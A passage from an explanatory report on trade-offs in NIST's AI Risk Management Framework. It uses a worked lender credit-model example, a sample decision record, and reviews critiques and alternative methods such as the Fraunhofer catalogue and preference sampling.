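| 2, private | 88% | 78% | 1,400 | 86.0% |
| 3, interpretable | 89% | 86% | 1,160 | 88.4% |

Model 2 offers more privacy than Model 1 but is less accurate, by two percentage points in group A and eight in group B. Judging this trade-off by the overall loss of 3.2 points would miss the difference between the groups. The overall loss is closer to group A's because that group is four times as large: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2.

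Before the tests, the lender had set a minimum accuracy of 84 per cent for each group. Without a model, its loan officers are correct in about 84 per cent of cases in both groups, and the lender saw no reason to use a system that served either group worse. Model 2 fails in group B, but would have passed if the lender had applied the minimum to overall accuracy instead. With 2,000 people in group B, a result of 86 per cent has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain why the other two models pass.

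The lender has ruled out only one version of private training, so it should try a larger epsilon or more records from group B before it gives up on differential privacy.

That leaves Models 1 and 3. Model 3 makes 80 more errors, all in group A, but it lets the lender give refused applicants reasons they can check and act on, such as debts that are too high for their income. If Model 3 refused 2,400 of the 10,000 applicants, the lender would be accepting one extra error for every 30 refused applicants who get a usable reason. More testing cannot show whether that is worthwhile, but it can show how many of the 80 errors are wrongful refusals and how many are loans to people who default. The difference matters because a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant, while a loan to someone who defaults hurts the lender too.

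Neither model has been shown to protect privacy, so both need a membership inference test, which for Model 3 should include the reasons it outputs. If both fail, the lender cannot simply return to Model 2, because it is still below the floor for group B. The lender has to change one of the models or keep relying on its loan officers.

### Writing the record

The Playbook's most direct instruction on trade-offs is to "document the basis for decisions" about them, under Manage 4.2. That outcome concerns improvements when a system is updated, so an organisation working through the Playbook in order might not reach it until after launch. The organisation should start the record much earlier, at Map 1.5, where NIST advises documenting trade-offs when they arise and planning traceable actions.

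The record can be short. The lender's might read:

> On 3 March, the credit risk committee approved Model 3 on condition that it passes the privacy test below. The committee's chair is responsible for this decision. On 10 January, before testing, the committee set a floor of 84 per cent accuracy for each group, to match our loan officers. Models 1 and 3 passed, but Model 2 failed with 78 per cent in group B. Model 3 makes 80 more errors than Model 1 per 10,000 applicants, all in group A. We accept these errors because Model 3 gives refused applicants reasons they can check and act on, which past applicants told us they wanted. The head of lending disagreed because of the cost of the errors. We defined fairness as meeting the floor in each group. We did not require equal false positive rates, because default rates differ between the groups and we would have had to miss more defaults in group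 B. We will publish the false positive rates before launch. We could not measure accuracy for people we refused in the past, because we do not know whether they would have repaid. In the privacy test, an attacker who sees the reasons must identify no more than 1 per cent of training records while wrongly flagging one in a thousand others. If Model 3 fails, loan officers will continue to decide without it. We will review this decision every six months, or at once if accuracy in either group falls below 84 per cent.

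The sentence that begins "We accept them because" gives the justification, and the rest lets a reader check it. Someone who cares more about accuracy can still disagree, but will know what the lender gave up, who is worse off as a result and who objected. NIST also recommends documenting the alternatives an organisation evaluated, its assumptions and how to contact the people involved, which would be sensible additions to a fuller version.

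An organisation that wants to publish its record may be able to use NIST's draft templates for public-facing documentation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the templates in July.

### Signs of a bad decision

An outside reviewer often sees only the record, but can learn a lot from what it leaves out. If it gives a single accuracy figure with no group sizes, the average may hide a serious loss, as it did with Model 2. Even results by group can mislead. Suppose group B includes 200 people over 65, and Model 3 is right for 68 per cent of them and 88 per cent of the other 1,800. The model still passes because its accuracy for the whole group is 86 per cent. For this reason, NIST recommends checking intersecting groups.

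Undated limits are another bad sign, especially when they fall just below the score of the chosen model. If the lender had wanted Model 2, it could have looked at the results and then announced a floor of 77 per cent. A reviewer should ask for a dated document that sets the limit and gives the reason for it. An organisation may have a good reason to change a limit after testing, such as mistakes in the test data, but the record should then give both limits and explain the change.

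Some records state the choice without giving a reason for it. "After carefully balancing accuracy and interpretability, the committee selected Model 3" would sound just as responsible if it named Model 1 instead. A real reason would not fit both models, because it depends on something that one offers and the other lacks.

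## How commentators judge the guidance

Commentators have mostly judged the framework as a whole and said little about its page on trade-offs. Some wrote about the 2022 drafts, which NIST later changed, so their objections need checking against the final text.

### What commentators welcomed

In *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Newman (2023) welcomed the final text on the day of its release. Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley, liked that it covers harm to individuals, society and the planet as well as to the company using the system. Newman also valued the dozens of outcomes that call for documentation, because developers' records were often haphazard. Documentation helps with trade-offs because outsiders can judge a developer's choice only if it is recorded.

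Newman's main reservation was that NIST does not explicitly define how the seven characteristics relate to the rest of the framework. A companion paper from Newman's research centre lists 150 narrower properties of trustworthiness and links them to stages of development and to the relevant outcomes in the framework. A team can use it to find guidance on a property such as the ability to opt out, but still has to weigh the properties against each other.

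EPIC mostly summarised the Playbook's *Manage* section, in an approving tone. It singled out as critical the advice to stop using AI tools that prove untrustworthy.

### No method for resolving conflicts

NIST names several conflicts and accepts that analysis alone cannot settle them, but it gives organisations no procedure for choosing. In its Roadmap, NIST calls balancing the characteristics a "key challenge" and says it intends to develop guidance with the wider community. This guidance was still on the Roadmap's list in July 2026, three and a half years after the framework came out. NIST gives no date for it and warns that its part in the Roadmap's work depends partly on resources.

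In NIST's defence, no single set of weights could suit every sector. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) compares NIST's framework with guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. All three accept that a characteristic's importance depends on context and that trade-offs may be necessary.

This explains why NIST sets no weights, but NIST could still offer a procedure for comparing options. Two existing methods do this while leaving the priorities to the organisation.

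### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems published a catalogue for assessing AI systems in 2021, before NIST's framework existed. The English version, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

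The assessment starts by rating the damage a failure in each dimension could do as low, medium or high. Assessors can skip a dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because a system whose failures did not matter could just as well produce random outputs. For each remaining dimension, the developer identifies the risks, sets criteria for an acceptable level, and documents the measures and tests that show the system meets them. The remaining risk is then classed as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

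Only then does the assessment look across the dimensions, using this rule:

| Remaining risks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one is unacceptable | Not trustworthy |
| None is unacceptable, but the developer cannot plausibly show that conflicts between dimensions explain all the non-negligible ones | Not trustworthy |
| None is unacceptable, and the developer plausibly shows that such conflicts make every non-negligible one hard to avoid | Can be trustworthy, if the developer also justifies its priorities |
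| All are negligible | Trustworthy |

A conflict can therefore excuse a moderate risk but never an unacceptable one, and the developer has to prove that the conflict exists. Suppose the lender in the earlier example finds that Model 3's reasons leak a little about its training records, and classes this risk as non-negligible but acceptable. The lender has to show that it could not reduce the leak without making the reasons less useful, and a general claim that explanations sometimes reveal data is not enough. If rounding a few numbers would stop the leak and leave the reasons as clear, Model 3 fails until the lender makes that change.

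The method assumes that people can sort very different risks into the same three classes, so that "unacceptable" means something similar for privacy and for reliability. It also relies on criteria that the developer sets. Poretschkin and colleagues give no numerical minimums, because a threshold that suits one application would be too strict or too lenient for another. A developer could still choose easy criteria, as it could under NIST's framework, but it has to justify them to the assessor. Someone in the organisation must also confirm the result and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

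### Sampling preferences

Sean Steinle of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, takes a more mathematical approach in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*. People often cannot state exact weights for privacy, fairness and so on, so Steinle tries a large number of possible weights:

1. Score each candidate model on every characteristic.
2. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
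3. Multiply each model's scores by the weights, add up the results and record which model has the highest total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. A model's trustworthiness score is the percentage of draws it wins.

The user controls the draws with a list of numbers called alpha, one for each characteristic. With three characteristics, an alpha of [1, 1, 1] makes every possible set of weights equally likely. An alpha of [5, 3, 3] gives the first characteristic the largest average weight, 5/11 or about 45 per cent. An alpha of [50, 30, 30] gives the same averages, but the draws stay much closer to them, which suits a user who is confident about the weights.

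Steinle tested the method on published scores for 21 older language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. With no characteristic favoured, GPT-4 won 44.9 per cent of the draws and only five models won any. The simpler approach of discarding a model only if another beats it on everything left at least 11 of the 21. GPT-4 won 94.0 per cent of the draws when Steinle favoured robustness, but a Llama 2 model won 87.7 per cent when he favoured privacy.

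The result depends on the scale of each score. Suppose the lender compares Models 1 and 3 on two characteristics: accuracy, where they score 0.892 and 0.884, and the share of refused applicants who understand the reasons for their refusal, which is 0.3 for Model 1 and 0.9 for Model 3. If w is the weight on accuracy, Model 3 wins whenever

0.6 × (1 − w) > 0.008 × w

This holds for any w below 0.987. If every weight is equally likely, Model 3 has a trustworthiness score of 98.7 per cent. But the lender might reasonably rescale accuracy so that the 84 per cent floor counts as 0 and 90 per cent counts as 1. The gap in accuracy then grows from 0.008 to 0.133, and Model 3's score drops to 81.8 per cent, although neither model has changed.

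A strength can make up for a weakness, as in any weighted sum, and the sampling does not enforce required levels. The lender should therefore remove any model that fails to meet a required level, such as Model 2, before sampling starts.

A high score means only that a model beats the others tested under most of the weights, so the best of several bad models could score 100 per cent. Coming a close second adds nothing to a model's score, and including a similar model can split the wins. Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 lowered GPT-4's score this way in a second set of tests.

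The method is most useful for finding out whether a disagreement about values affects the choice of model. If Model 3 ranks first under every set of weights the lender's committee considers reasonable, members can agree on the model without agreeing on the weights. If the top model changes with the weights, they know which disagreement about the weights they have to settle.

### No limit on acceptable risk

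In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) point out that NIST's final framework does not specify how much risk is acceptable. They want regulators to set a limit for each major risk from advanced AI, and developers to show that they stay below it. Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 10,000 for a widespread, significant increase in discrimination. They compare this to nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

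They do not discuss trade-offs between characteristics, but the lack of limits affects those trade-offs too, because an organisation that sets its own required levels can justify almost any balance.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022), a US civil rights group, had raised a similar concern about the second draft. It thought the draft left unclear how anyone would decide which risks were "highest" and "lowest". It also thought it unrealistic to expect companies to give up a profitable tool because of voluntary guidance. NIST's Roadmap also lists guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances as future work.

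NIST tells organisations to stop development and deployment safely when the risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring. Wasil and colleagues strongly agree with that principle and credit NIST with giving people a common language for risk, but they would like a regulator to apply the principle.

They propose limits only for high-risk, advanced AI, and these would be hard to extend to every system the framework covers. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a small lender has no comparable data on the chance that its model will cause serious discrimination. Limits would also leave many trade-offs unresolved. For example, Models 1 and 3 both met the lender's accuracy floor, and the lender still had to choose between them.

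The EU expert group's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are firmer in saying that developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. The group also says that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other aims.

Suppose every version of the lender's model either is too inaccurate for group B or leaks too much private data. Under NIST's instruction to stop, the lender has to ask whether the risk is unacceptable. Under the EU guidelines, it has to ask whether any available compromise is acceptable, so it cannot defend a bad version as the best of those it tried. Like NIST's framework, the EU guidelines are not binding, and deciding what is "ethically acceptable" still takes judgement, but they explicitly include abandoning the system as a possible outcome of weighing a trade-off.

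### Too little on not building a system

The ACLU also wanted more guidance on whether to build or use an AI system at all. It acknowledged that the second draft mentioned "go/no-go" decisions and shutting systems down, but objected that NIST made stopping a project sound drastic. It argued that stopping should be routine, even when a system is only "marginally more harmful or more opaque" than a simpler solution.

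The ACLU gave the example of a system that detects fraudulent claims for public benefits. A government might pay millions to build the system, millions more to audit it, and still more to compensate people who wrongly lost their benefits. Not using the system could be cheaper overall, even if the government paid out more in benefits. The ACLU worried that NIST's "pro-innovation" stance would lead readers to assume the high-tech option was better.

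NIST's instruction to stop when risks are unacceptable does not address this objection, because the draft already contained nearly the same sentence. The Playbook does more to address it. EPIC's summary of *Manage* includes advice under four outcomes to decommission systems that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST also suggests giving risk teams the resources to consider non-automated alternatives and to keep a record of failed designs. The draft Playbook had already told organisations to consider non-AI solutions before designing a system, but the ACLU wanted them to keep doing so afterwards, and the advice in *Manage* partly meets that request.

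NIST's guidance still does not fully match what the ACLU asked for. A system that is slightly worse than a simple alternative may be well within an organisation's risk tolerance, so the advice on decommissioning would not apply to it. The ACLU also asked organisations to publish in advance the conditions under which they would withdraw a system. NIST suggests that organisations set and review thresholds for deactivating a system, but EPIC's summary includes no action on publishing those thresholds.

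The ACLU also complained that the draft gave affected communities only a "consultative" role, and said they should be key decision-makers. NIST did not go that far in the Playbook, which gives them no veto. Letting these communities decide would not remove the trade-off, because they may disagree among themselves. For example, an applicant whom Model 3 correctly refuses may be glad of the reasons, while one whom it wrongly refuses might have preferred Model 1.

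The ACLU also wanted people to be able to correct inaccurate information and contest decisions. Interpretability is worth less without these options. If the lender accepts 80 more errors so that applicants get reasons, the applicants gain much less when they have no way to challenge a refusal.

### What the revision may change

The White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither misinformation nor climate change is one of the seven characteristics, although one outcome calls for organisations to assess a system's environmental impact. Removing the references to diversity, equity and inclusion could affect trade-offs more, because it may weaken the guidance on fairness.

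The extent depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. On a narrow reading, NIST could delete passages such as the Playbook's advice to seek outside expertise where an organisation lacks diversity, and leave the fairness characteristic unchanged. The 2020 Act supports this reading, since Congress included bias among the aspects of trustworthiness it asked NIST to define. On a broader reading, NIST might also cut its advice to test results by group. A lender that followed the new version might then miss how much accuracy Model 2 loses in group B.

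The White House presented the change as part of an effort to protect free speech and keep social agendas out of AI. A supporter could add that definitions of fairness conflict, so choosing one is a political decision that a measurement agency should leave to legislators and courts. Laws against discrimination also apply regardless of what NIST writes.

NIST does not impose a definition of fairness in version 1.0. It asks organisations to look for differences between groups and explain their choices. A group's error rate is a measurement, and people who reject every diversity policy may still want to know if a medical model fails more often for older patients. Removing the advice on group testing would therefore harm decisions about trade-offs far more than removing the passages on diversity among staff and advisers.

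NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the revised framework by early December 2026. In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page stated only that version 1.0 was being revised, and the Roadmap carried a similar notice in July. Some other websites describe a version 1.1 or 2.0, but neither appeared on those NIST pages.

US agencies now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so searches for the new text should include that term as well as "AI". NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, already uses the new term.

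More specific guidance may come from profiles, which apply the framework to a particular sector or use. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced one for services such as power and water in an April NIST concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*. They promise to cover trade-offs between competing AI techniques. These differ from trade-offs between characteristics, but the choice of technique often determines how the characteristics are balanced. For example, a controller that follows fixed rules is easier to explain than a neural network but may predict electricity demand less accurately.

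Sheh and Stanley also say that critical infrastructure needs explainability and has a heightened need for adversarial robustness. Vassilev's presentation uses those two as an example of a trade-off, so operators will need the profile to help them decide what to do when they cannot fully achieve both.
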